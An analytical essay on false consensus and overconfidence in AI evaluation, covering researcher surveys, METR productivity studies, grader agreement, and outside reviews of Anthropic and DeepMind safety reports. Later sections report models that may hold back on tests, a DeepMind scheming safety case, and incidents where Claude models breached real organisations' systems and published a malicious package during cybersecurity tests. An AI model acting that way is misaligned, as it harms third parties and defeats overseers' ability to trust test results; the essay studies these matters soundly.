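In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) found no difference, on average, between trials with and without blinded patients, healthcare providers or outcome assessors. When they compared trials not described as double-blind with trials that were, across 74 meta-analyses, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.02. This result seriously challenges the belief that blinding matters everywhere, though the researchers still recommend it as a safeguard and want their study to be replicated.

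Moustgaard and colleagues compared separate trials, which may differ in their patients, size and general quality as well as in blinding, while Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared judgments of the same patients within a trial. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a 2023 meta-analysis, rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate for comparisons within trials and low for comparisons between trials. It concludes that unblinded assessors probably overestimate benefits. The comparisons within trials are more relevant to an evaluator who reads ambiguous transcripts and knows which company's model produced them, because these comparisons hold the evidence fixed and change only what the assessor knows.

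## What surveys and forecasts show about AI researchers

A few studies have measured AI researchers, so the argument does not rest entirely on studies of students, doctors and forensic psychologists. In some, researchers guessed what their colleagues think. Others tested how well developers judged the effect of AI on their own work. The most recent studies measure how often people agree when they grade safety research or the behaviour of AI models.

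### Guessing what colleagues believe

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies language models. They said whether they agreed with each of 32 statements, then predicted what share of active researchers in the field would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20 percent to 80–100 percent. The survey ran in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and many of the opinions are now out of date, but the researchers' errors in predicting each other's views are still informative.

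| Statement | Researchers who agreed | Average prediction | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% | +30 |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% | −29 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% | −23 |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% | +22 |
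| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% | −14 |
| Models trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% | −2 |

The average predictions in the table all fall between 47 and 65 percent, although actual agreement ranges from 17 to 88 percent. Michael and colleagues offer one explanation, that people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle. They also suggest that social media may amplify controversy.

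A test for false consensus would need separate predictions from people who agreed with a statement and people who disagreed. Michael and colleagues did not report these, but the averages for everyone set some limits. Even if all of the 17 percent who believed in scaling chose the top range, with a midpoint of 90 percent, the other 83 percent must have guessed about 38 percent on average to produce the overall figure of 47. On average, then, people who rejected the view thought it at least twice as common as it was, and underestimated support for their own position by more than 20 points.

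That does not rule out false consensus. The same average of 47 percent would result if believers guessed 66 percent and sceptics 43, a 23-point gap in the direction the theory predicts. It would also result if believers guessed 30 percent and sceptics about 50, the opposite of false consensus.

Researchers who were more confident in their predictions were not more accurate. The 5 percent who were completely confident missed by an average of 20.9 points, the largest error of any group, while those who were only slightly confident missed by 18.5, the smallest. The difference is modest, and only about 16 people were completely confident, but the result fits the finding that students were overconfident in their predictions about their roommates.

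Some of the apparent prediction errors may come from the sample, since only about 5 percent of eligible researchers took part and nearly three-quarters of the participants were academics. For instance, 85 percent of academics agreed that other disciplines are valuable, compared with 68 percent of people in industry. Even the industry figure was well above the average prediction of 53 percent, so the sample cannot explain the whole error.

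Two years later, the company AE Studio used a similar design to survey about 125 researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, say they were looking for results like the false consensus effect. Most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) within five years, but they predicted that the community did. They also predicted colleagues would see alignment research and AI capabilities work as incompatible, when most thought the two compatible. They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their colleagues valued high intelligence.

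In the forecasts about general intelligence, many researchers must have wrongly believed they were in a minority. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can occur together with false consensus.

The alignment researchers were much better at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising. That may be because papers and job choices reveal those preferences more than they reveal private doubts about timelines. Like the NLP survey, this one compared only the totals, but Berg and colleagues released the anonymised answers, so anyone could check whether respondents' guesses followed their own views.

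In a newer survey, how accurately AI researchers guessed their peers' forecasts depended on the form of the question. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers in May 2024 when AI would have experiences such as seeing or feeling pain. Some gave a probability for each of several dates, and their median for 2034 was 25 percent. Others named the year by which the chance would reach a given level, and their median year for a 50 percent chance was 2050. Researchers generally thought their peers' forecasts were earlier than they actually were, but those who named years guessed the group's timeline accurately. Even an accurate median can hide projection, because people with early and late forecasts may each guess that others agree with them, and their errors may cancel out. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*,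 asked 67 experts similar questions about their peers.

No published survey appears to have asked safety evaluators how they interpret a test result and how many colleagues they think would agree.

### How well developers judge their own work

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial of how AI tools affect software developers' speed. Fortune reports that the 16 experienced developers did some of their work with AI tools and expected the tools to speed them up. Instead, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, according to Dubach (2026).

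The developers had done the work themselves, so inexperience does not explain the mistake. But they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. An evaluator who is sure that better prompts would not have raised a model's score is also guessing about something she has not observed. The trial does not show how certain the developers were, so it is better evidence of biased estimates than of overconfidence.

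The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, which were far weaker than today's. METR began another trial that August with more developers and newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that the results were unreliable. Many developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse, the trial will understate the speedup. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) found posts that nevertheless presented that report as proof of an 18 percent productivity boost.

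That same month, METR estimated from coding transcripts that AI made seven of its technical staff 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks where they used it. The note's author believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower, because people probably do not produce ten times as much value even when they do particular tasks ten times faster.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, students and managers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. One of METR's examples helps explain the difference. A researcher spends 10 percent of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the researcher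 can report being 3.9 times as fast. But if the website wasn't much needed, the value of the researcher's work hardly increased.

METR found reasons to doubt even the lower figures. It examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could see public results, it was confident that the respondents had overstated the gain. Respondents also recalled that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, in the middle of the period when the trial measured a slowdown. Both findings can be true, because the survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, and the survey question was about value rather than speed. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI.

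METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates toward the truth. If so, knowing about a specific, measured error may help people more than the general warnings about false consensus that failed with students at Brown. But METR acknowledges that its staff may have corrected too far, or may do different work from everyone else. METR is also judging its own staff, and the explanation it favors makes them look the most accurate.

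### What "four times as productive" means

Anthropic asked its technical staff a similar question about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in an April 2026 system card. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic reports that estimates of the productivity gain, compared with having no AI, varied widely and had a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". Anthropic took the figure seriously and said it matched the company's own experience. But it estimated that overall AI progress had sped up less than twofold, and that a doubling, its threshold for dangerous automation of AI research, would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

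Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that "productivity uplift" could be the answer to any of these questions:

- How much faster would everyone have to work, without AI, for the company to be as well off as it is now?
- How many times more staff would the company need, without AI, to be as well off?
- How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI?
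- What share of the work did AI do?

The researcher with the website could answer 3.9 to the question about last week's work and barely more than 1 to the question about working faster. The Redwood Research post puts the true answer to the second question at about 1.55 for Anthropic, with low confidence, and suggests that well-informed employees would answer closer to 1.5 than to 4.

The choice of meaning affects the safety conclusion. Redwood Research uses a simple model in which faster staff speed up research with diminishing effect, because experiments also need computing power. If everyone works L times faster and computing power stays the same, overall progress speeds up by

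(2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3.

The factor of two-thirds is the assumed share of progress that comes from better algorithms; the rest comes from larger training runs. If L is 4, progress is about 1.75 times as fast, and a doubling requires an L of about 5.3. Anthropic's tenfold increase would mean an L of 40 and progress more than five times as fast, although the model may not hold for numbers that large. The exponent is also a guess. Values of 0.3 and 0.7, which the post calls somewhat plausible, give speedups of about 1.3 and 2.1 when L is 4.

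Anthropic's conclusion is much easier to accept if its staff were counting time saved on tasks like the website. METR suspects that they may have been, and that this led them to overestimate the gain. Readers cannot tell without the wording of the question. Employees may also have interpreted it differently from one another, in which case the average combines answers to several questions. The missing wording fits the prediction that reports leave out interpretive steps that seem obvious to their writers. But the survey was only one of several arguments in a long document, so Anthropic may have left the wording out to be brief.

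Anthropic also followed up on several claims by employees, made in the first weeks of internal use, that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. Each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Because the company concentrated on positive claims, it was less likely to find contributions that people had underrated. These first impressions overstated what the model could do, which makes a dangerous-capability threshold look closer, so the errors did not make the model seem safer.

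### How often expert judges agree

Testing whether evaluators overestimate agreement requires knowing how much they actually agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement among ten AI safety researchers as part of a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

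Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals on the same question, researchers from the other pair shared that preference 53 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. For strongly held preferences, the figure was still only 59 percent. After discussion, agreement on strongly held preferences rose to 68 percent, but agreement across all preferences was 49 percent, so discussion did not increase agreement overall.

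The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, chosen because a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal in 77 percent of these pairs. That estimate sometimes combines scores from two people, but in the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent. Both figures describe unusually clear cases, and 53 percent is a better guide to how often these researchers agreed on unfiltered pairs.

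The discussions are also relevant to the prediction that evaluators will attribute dissent to ignorance or misunderstanding. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 26 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal or did not know about relevant earlier work. In 44 percent, the two researchers had different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, or weighed qualities such as novelty and importance differently. If both researchers were equally likely to be the one who had missed something, a researcher who assumed it was her colleague would have been right only about 13 percent of the time.

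Baig and colleagues did not ask the researchers how often they expected others to agree, so the study cannot show false consensus. Its results can still illustrate how large the error could be, since a researcher who expected 70% of colleagues to share her preference before discussion would have overestimated agreement by 17 points.

Judging a proposal is partly a matter of taste, while grading a transcript is closer to what safety evaluators do. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception between AI agents, had two crowd workers grade each of 53 transcripts. They gave the same answer 68 percent of the time on one set of questions and 76 percent on another. These figures look respectable until one allows for chance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

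κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa was 0.27 for the first set and 0.14 for the second, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 56 and 72 percent agreement. The gap between raw agreement and kappa was wider in *DelegationBench* (2026). Two reviewers agreed on 95.5 percent of 200 actions by AI agents, but kappa was only 0.17 because both had marked nearly everything correct. They disagreed about whether to count an action as correct when the agent substituted a safer one.

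Some of the disagreements in *Inter-Agent Influence* came from different ways of understanding a question, though crowd workers may also be less careful than professional evaluators. One question was whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. The study's scorer counted an offer made at any point in the conversation, as the question's writer intended. The graders each independently excluded offers made after the other agent had rejected the proposal, presumably because they saw any later concession as a separate matter.

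Graders can agree more closely than this, even on deception. In *Four Bridges* (2026), three people used a detailed set of rules to classify the behaviour of AI agents in 24 runs of a game. Their agreement was 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. By convention, that score supports only tentative conclusions. One of the rules that caused trouble concerned an agent that deceives another and later becomes more open.

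In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), two experts checked whether AI responses to physical hazards included the source of the risk, a suitable next action and, where relevant, a clarifying question or safety constraints. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.97 to 1, so narrow criteria can almost eliminate disagreement about what a response contains. It is much harder to write a checklist for deciding whether a model is confused or deceiving someone, which the experts did not have to do.

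## Developers' safety reports compared with outside readings

Outside reviewers have examined several AI developers' safety reports and explained where they would have drawn different conclusions from the same evidence. Because these reviews concern real models, they are closer to release decisions than surveys of researchers are. But any sign of naive realism or false consensus has to come from what people wrote.

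### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was close to automating AI research. The company's usual tests no longer helped much. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set. It scored 0.613 on another, where Anthropic would have ruled out the skills of an entry-level researcher if the score had been below 0.6.

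Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks). The company reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

At first, though, five of the 16 had given answers that implied more risk than "unlikely". Anthropic sent these five follow-up messages. In the model's system card, it said that they had been forecasting "an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also said it expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous in future.

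In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR called the sentence about "none of the participants" inaccurate because one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and had counted the missing answer as a no. In METR's summary, 15 people put the chance below 50 percent, some only after the follow-up, and one did not answer.

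METR expected Anthropic to correct this. It also expected the company to add the word "modest", because the risk report didn't mention that staff had considered only modest improvements to the scaffolding. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed these changes.

The options staff had to choose from matter more than the missing answer. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 30 percent, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have published the same sentence, even though a 30 percent chance is far from remote. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people write in any figure.

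METR also thought the wording might have encouraged low answers. Staff read in the survey's title and opening line that their replies would help rule ASL-4, the next of Anthropic's safety levels, in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR classed the wording as a minor issue, along with the small sample. If nobody in a random sample of 16 holds a view, then at the usual 95 percent confidence level, as many as one in six of all staff could still hold it.

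A more serious concern was whether staff could answer such a question accurately. METR cited its own trial, in which developers had misjudged how AI affected their speed. It particularly doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it might do with better elicitation. The 16 staff members' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent, so they evidently had different experiences with it. Some of that spread may reflect different jobs, because Anthropic had deliberately included people from research and infrastructure.

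Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree with the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
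| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR based its agreement with the risk report's conclusion largely on evidence from outside the report. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also shown METR private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the published report.

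The second row of the table covers the inference from the survey to the level of risk. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to replace an entry-level researcher cannot replace a whole research staff. That inference is sound, but METR replied that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing everyone. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis, and people only chose the direction, progress might still become much faster. The survey's 16 answers about entry-level researchers would not settle whether this could happen, even if they were all accurate.

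Anthropic also used AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that automation would become dangerous in AI research first. METR thought the assumption was probably right, but wanted an argument for it.

### What an innocent explanation would require

Anthropic's decision to question only the five people with higher answers fits the prediction that evaluators will attribute dissent to misunderstanding. But the five may have misunderstood, since "drop-in replacement" can mean many things, and someone who says he was imagining an easier job knows best what he imagined. Anthropic also had a practical reason to start with the high answers, because only those might have required new safeguards. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

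One-sided checking can make a survey more accurate. Suppose that 20 of 100 employees think a model qualifies and 80 do not, and that one in ten of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The first count of people who say the model qualifies is then 18 + 8 = 26. If the company questions only those 26 people and clears up the eight mistakes, the count falls to 18, which is closer to the true figure of 20. If a quarter of the remaining 18 also change their answers because the conversation makes them uncomfortable, the count falls to 13 or 14, about as far below the true figure as the first count was above it.

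If several people misunderstood the question, as Anthropic says, some of the other 11, who answered "unlikely", may have misunderstood it too. Someone who pictured an easier threshold than Anthropic intended, and still thought it unlikely, would presumably think the real one unlikely as well. But someone who pictured a harder threshold might have given a higher answer after a clarifying conversation. To show that misunderstanding explains the result, Anthropic would need to ask a random sample of the 11 the same clarifying questions and find that they stood by their answers.

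There is some support for the prediction that reports will omit interpretive steps that seem obvious. Anthropic left the five first answers out of the risk report, but it could easily have done so to keep a table short, since it had already published them in the system card. Brevity does not explain why Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no, because "15 of 16" would have taken no more room. The word "clearly" in its message to METR suggests that whoever made the decision thought it needed no explanation. But it may have been a simple slip, and one word in private correspondence is weak evidence of what anyone was thinking.

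Anthropic did not ask its staff what they thought the other 15 had answered, so the data cannot be used to test the prediction that people's estimates of agreement will follow their own readings.

### Eighteen answers about Mythos Preview

Anthropic repeated the exercise with 18 people for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that one person thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more saw a 50 percent chance that it could after three months of work on its scaffolding. "We suspect those numbers would go down with a clarifying dialogue," Anthropic wrote. The numbers had gone down after such a dialogue for the previous model, but Anthropic did not hold one this time.

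The earlier experience is weaker support than it looks because Anthropic had followed up only with people who gave high answers. The number of high answers could therefore fall but not rise. If the company had also questioned people who gave low answers, upward and downward corrections might have cancelled out.

Before any follow-up, the two surveys gave almost the same result. Five of 16 people (31 percent) gave a higher answer about Opus 4.6, and five of 18 (28 percent) gave one about Mythos Preview. A reader who compared only the headline results would have seen a jump from none to five. Mythos Preview was much more capable, but the share of higher first answers did not rise. This suggests that small surveys of this kind are not sensitive enough to track changes in capability, or that people's idea of a replacement shifts as models improve.

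This case fits the prediction about dissent better than the Opus 4.6 survey does, because Anthropic suggested, before asking its colleagues, that they would lower their answers. False consensus would lead the writer to expect colleagues to move toward the company's own conclusion, but so would ordinary learning from the previous survey, even if the writer overlooked its one-sided design. Anthropic also wrote "suspect" and told readers that it had not checked. To separate the explanations, each of Anthropic's report writers could predict how many of the 18 people would raise their answers and how many would lower them, and then someone who did not know the first answers could interview all 18. If false consensus influenced the predictions, they would correlate with the writers' own opinions of the model.

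The system card counts against the prediction about omitted steps. Anthropic published the unfavourable first answers and acknowledged that it had relied less on the answers than on its Responsible Scaling Officer's qualitative judgment when it concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. The officer had formed that judgment after talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic called this an informed decision whose basis was "inherently difficult" to make legible. People who mistook their own reading for plain fact would be unlikely to notice that difficulty. Outsiders still could not check the judgment, but they could examine the failures Anthropic published to support it, such as a tutorial in which a user caught four factual errors.

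Anthropic relied on similar reasoning for its next frontier model but did not report a staff vote on replacement. The June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 cites daily use of the model, a steady trend in test scores, and internal measures of research speed that Anthropic published only in part. It also gives examples of mistakes from 886 everyday uses. The largest group consisted of 41 uses, about 5 percent, in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact. Anthropic did not estimate how often its human researchers do the same, so the figure cannot show how far the model fell short of them.

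METR tested Mythos 5 for the same card, using 38 of its hardest software tasks. It concluded that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. It could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks, and wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information. Anthropic correctly described this as consistent with its own conclusion, but it had written that the model did "not seem close" to replacing its researchers, and METR's finding does not support that much confidence. The card's opening summary mentions the agreement but not that METR was less sure.

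### Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people spent about one day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim for them beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft.

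DeepMind's argument has a simple structure:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the best humans and situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the disagreement is about the premises and what their terms mean. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case. Elsewhere it had described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide what counts. Barrett and colleagues replied that a developer must state the scale of harm its safety case covers, because otherwise nobody can review the case. They defined severe harm themselves as losses above $1 billion,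 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

They then challenged the first premise with two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software error. Neither accident required stealth, which suggests people under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm without it.

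The strength of this challenge depends on how harm is defined. Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only the CrowdStrike case meets it. Under DeepMind's phrase about harm to humanity, even a worldwide computer outage might not count. Both sides could read about the same two accidents and become more convinced that they were right. One would expect this kind of misunderstanding from the research on construal, and DeepMind would have prevented much of it by defining its phrase.

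Barrett and colleagues found similar gaps in the definitions of other terms. "Internal deployment" might mean use by some DeepMind teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. "The model" might mean the language model alone or the model together with its tools and memory. DeepMind's staff presumably knew which they meant, so these gaps fit the prediction that writers leave out what seems obvious to them. But the reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had been used to decide on a release or written as exploratory research. They judged it by the standards of a release decision, and if it was exploratory research, many of the omissions need no psychological explanation.

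DeepMind cited two papers as "expert consensus" that situational awareness is necessary. Barrett and colleagues thought the papers supported at most a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" for the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees.

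Showing that DeepMind's phrase "expert consensus" reflects false consensus would require surveying the experts and establishing that DeepMind's writers overestimated agreement because they held the view themselves. DeepMind also cited papers that disagree about how much situational awareness a model would need, and of what kind, so its writers knew that experts differed on part of the question. They may have used the phrase to separate published opinion from test results. Even so, it could lead a reader to take two papers for a settled view of the field.

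For the second premise, DeepMind relied on tests. The reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. In symbols, for a claim C and evidence E,

odds of C after the evidence = odds of C before × P(E | C) / P(E | not C).

They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the best human level of stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the broader claim that the model lacked such stealth in real use. They gave the same two ratings to the corresponding claims about situational awareness.

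The same results can support the two claims to very different degrees, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model that lacks the ability does badly on the tests 90 percent of the time, and a model that reliably shows the ability on those tasks does badly only 20 percent of the time. A bad result then multiplies the odds of the narrow claim, about the tests, by 4.5, which raises even odds to 82 percent. The broad claim, about real use, must also be weighed against the possibility that the model has the ability but does badly because the tasks are unlike real work or because it is holding back. If such a model would do badly 60 percent of the time, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which gives 60 percent. An evaluator who treats success in the tests and success in real use as the same thing will therefore report 82 percent confidence in the broad claim when the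 evidence supports only 60 percent.

Barrett and colleagues did not publish figures of this kind because they considered the inputs too subjective. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its output not directly useful. Their ratings are therefore expert opinions, like those they were reviewing. The team also deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter a developer's tendency to look for confirmation. This approach finds gaps well, but it tends to make a case look worse than a neutral reading would.

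They also credited DeepMind with being unusually explicit about the safety case's argument and some of the objections that might defeat it, and they attributed the gaps to the state of the field. People who list possible objections to their own argument have noticed at least some of the ways others might interpret the evidence differently.

### Anthropic's second reading of its own transcripts

The clearest published change of interpretation took place within Anthropic. In July 2026, the company searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The prompts described the tests as simulations with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and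 ran.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic wrote that the model had believed this. The company considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test), but it criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone.

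In September, Anthropic gave a different account of the same transcripts. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless. "We should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed," it wrote, when the only basis was what the model had said.

Experiments had changed the company's mind. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the transcript and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of output from the incident, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

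This resembles the hypothetical transcript in which one evaluator sees confusion and another sees deception. Anthropic reported the models' actions accurately, but it inferred a belief from a statement and treated that inference as settled enough to classify the incidents. The July article carried a general notice at the top that it reflected current understanding, but readers could not tell from the notice which sentence was doubtful.

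Another reassuring result came in July, when Anthropic reported that the newest of the three models had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. The company considered the three incidents consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that they were too few to be confident. Researchers later reran the newest model from the same transcript, and it continued the attack in most of the reruns, which supported the company's caution.

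The strongest form of naive realism would not easily explain such a reversal, because Anthropic found fault with its own reading and published the correction before any outside investigator had reported. Anthropic had begun searching on July 23 and published a week later, and it attributed the limits of its first analysis to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Haste is a good explanation for the limited analysis, but it explains less well why Anthropic stated the result so firmly, since a hurried writer can still write that the model "stated" something rather than "believed" it.

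Preparing for outside scrutiny helped Anthropic find a fourth incident, from January. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, the company came across a set that its first search had missed, and the incident was in it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. It has also agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. The September account is still Anthropic's own interpretation. For example, the evidence from inside the models only weakly suggested that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state.

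In other cases, only the company has read the transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The company searched the affected chats for harmful biological content using an AI model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 others and found no "clearly concerning" misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. The staff may well be right, but whether a conversation is clearly concerning is as open to interpretation as whether a model is confused, and a second group of readers could have shown how much the judgment depended on who made it.

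### How far outsiders disagree

Other outside reviews have mostly accepted developers' conclusions. In 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models sabotaging the work of the organisations that use them was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) largely agreed, although for many claims the reviewers had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. In March 2026, METR reviewed the equivalent report on Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low, but it considered several of the supporting claims weak. For that review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

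Less formal critics have also accepted a decision while objecting to how the company reached it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi thought Anthropic had been right to release that model under its existing safety level but that its process for deciding was "breaking down". Commenting on the August risk report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi complained that the company conceded several objections but left its conclusions unchanged. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in 2025 that several developers often did not explain why their test results supported their conclusions about safety.

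Developers and outside readers disagreed mostly about what the test scores meant, and less about the scores themselves. The research group Epoch AI compared the scores that developers reported on one benchmark with independent results and found that most of them matched. This makes it unlikely that developers routinely misreport their numbers, but the benchmark tested general ability, not dangerous behaviour, and a matching score does not show that anyone tried hard enough to draw out a model's full ability. METR likewise reported that, apart from the miscounted answer, Anthropic's summaries of its survey and monitoring were generally consistent with the private material METR saw.

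Naive realism would produce this pattern, since it concerns how people interpret facts, not whether they report them honestly. The pattern would also appear if safety evidence were simply hard to interpret and everyone involved knew it. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to know how sure developers were and how much they expected others to agree, and none of these reviews measured either.

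The outside readings are also a skewed sample. Reviewers can criticise a survey question only if the developer has described the survey, and they would have little to correct if a company published only "we judged the risk to be low". Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear so often here partly because they disclosed more than they had to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers more companies. It describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but all four had agreed to take part.

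Developers can also influence which reviews appear. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could veto publication of the review of its 16-person survey. It made no redactions and allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information. A run of mild reviews is weaker evidence that outsiders agree with developers if the developers could have vetoed harsher ones.

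## How an AI company differs from a campus experiment

The Stanford students who decided whether to wear a sandwich board made a personal choice, alone, in a few minutes. An evaluator at an AI company answers a technical question, together with colleagues, for an employer that wants to release the model. Some of these differences should make her more prone than a student to overconfidence or false consensus, and others less, but nobody appears to have measured their net effect.

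### A right answer that arrives late

The question of whether a model failed a task on purpose has a right answer, so people will probably expect more agreement about it than about a matter of taste. Most people accept that others prefer white bread, but someone who regards a question as factual will expect competent colleagues to answer it as she does. As in Vanberg's model, how much agreement she should expect depends on how often she is right. She needs feedback to learn how often that is, and she gets very little of it on the most serious questions.

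Weather forecasters get a great deal of feedback. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that when American forecasters gave a certain probability of rain, it rained about that often. The forecasters made hundreds of forecasts a year and learned each outcome within a day or so.

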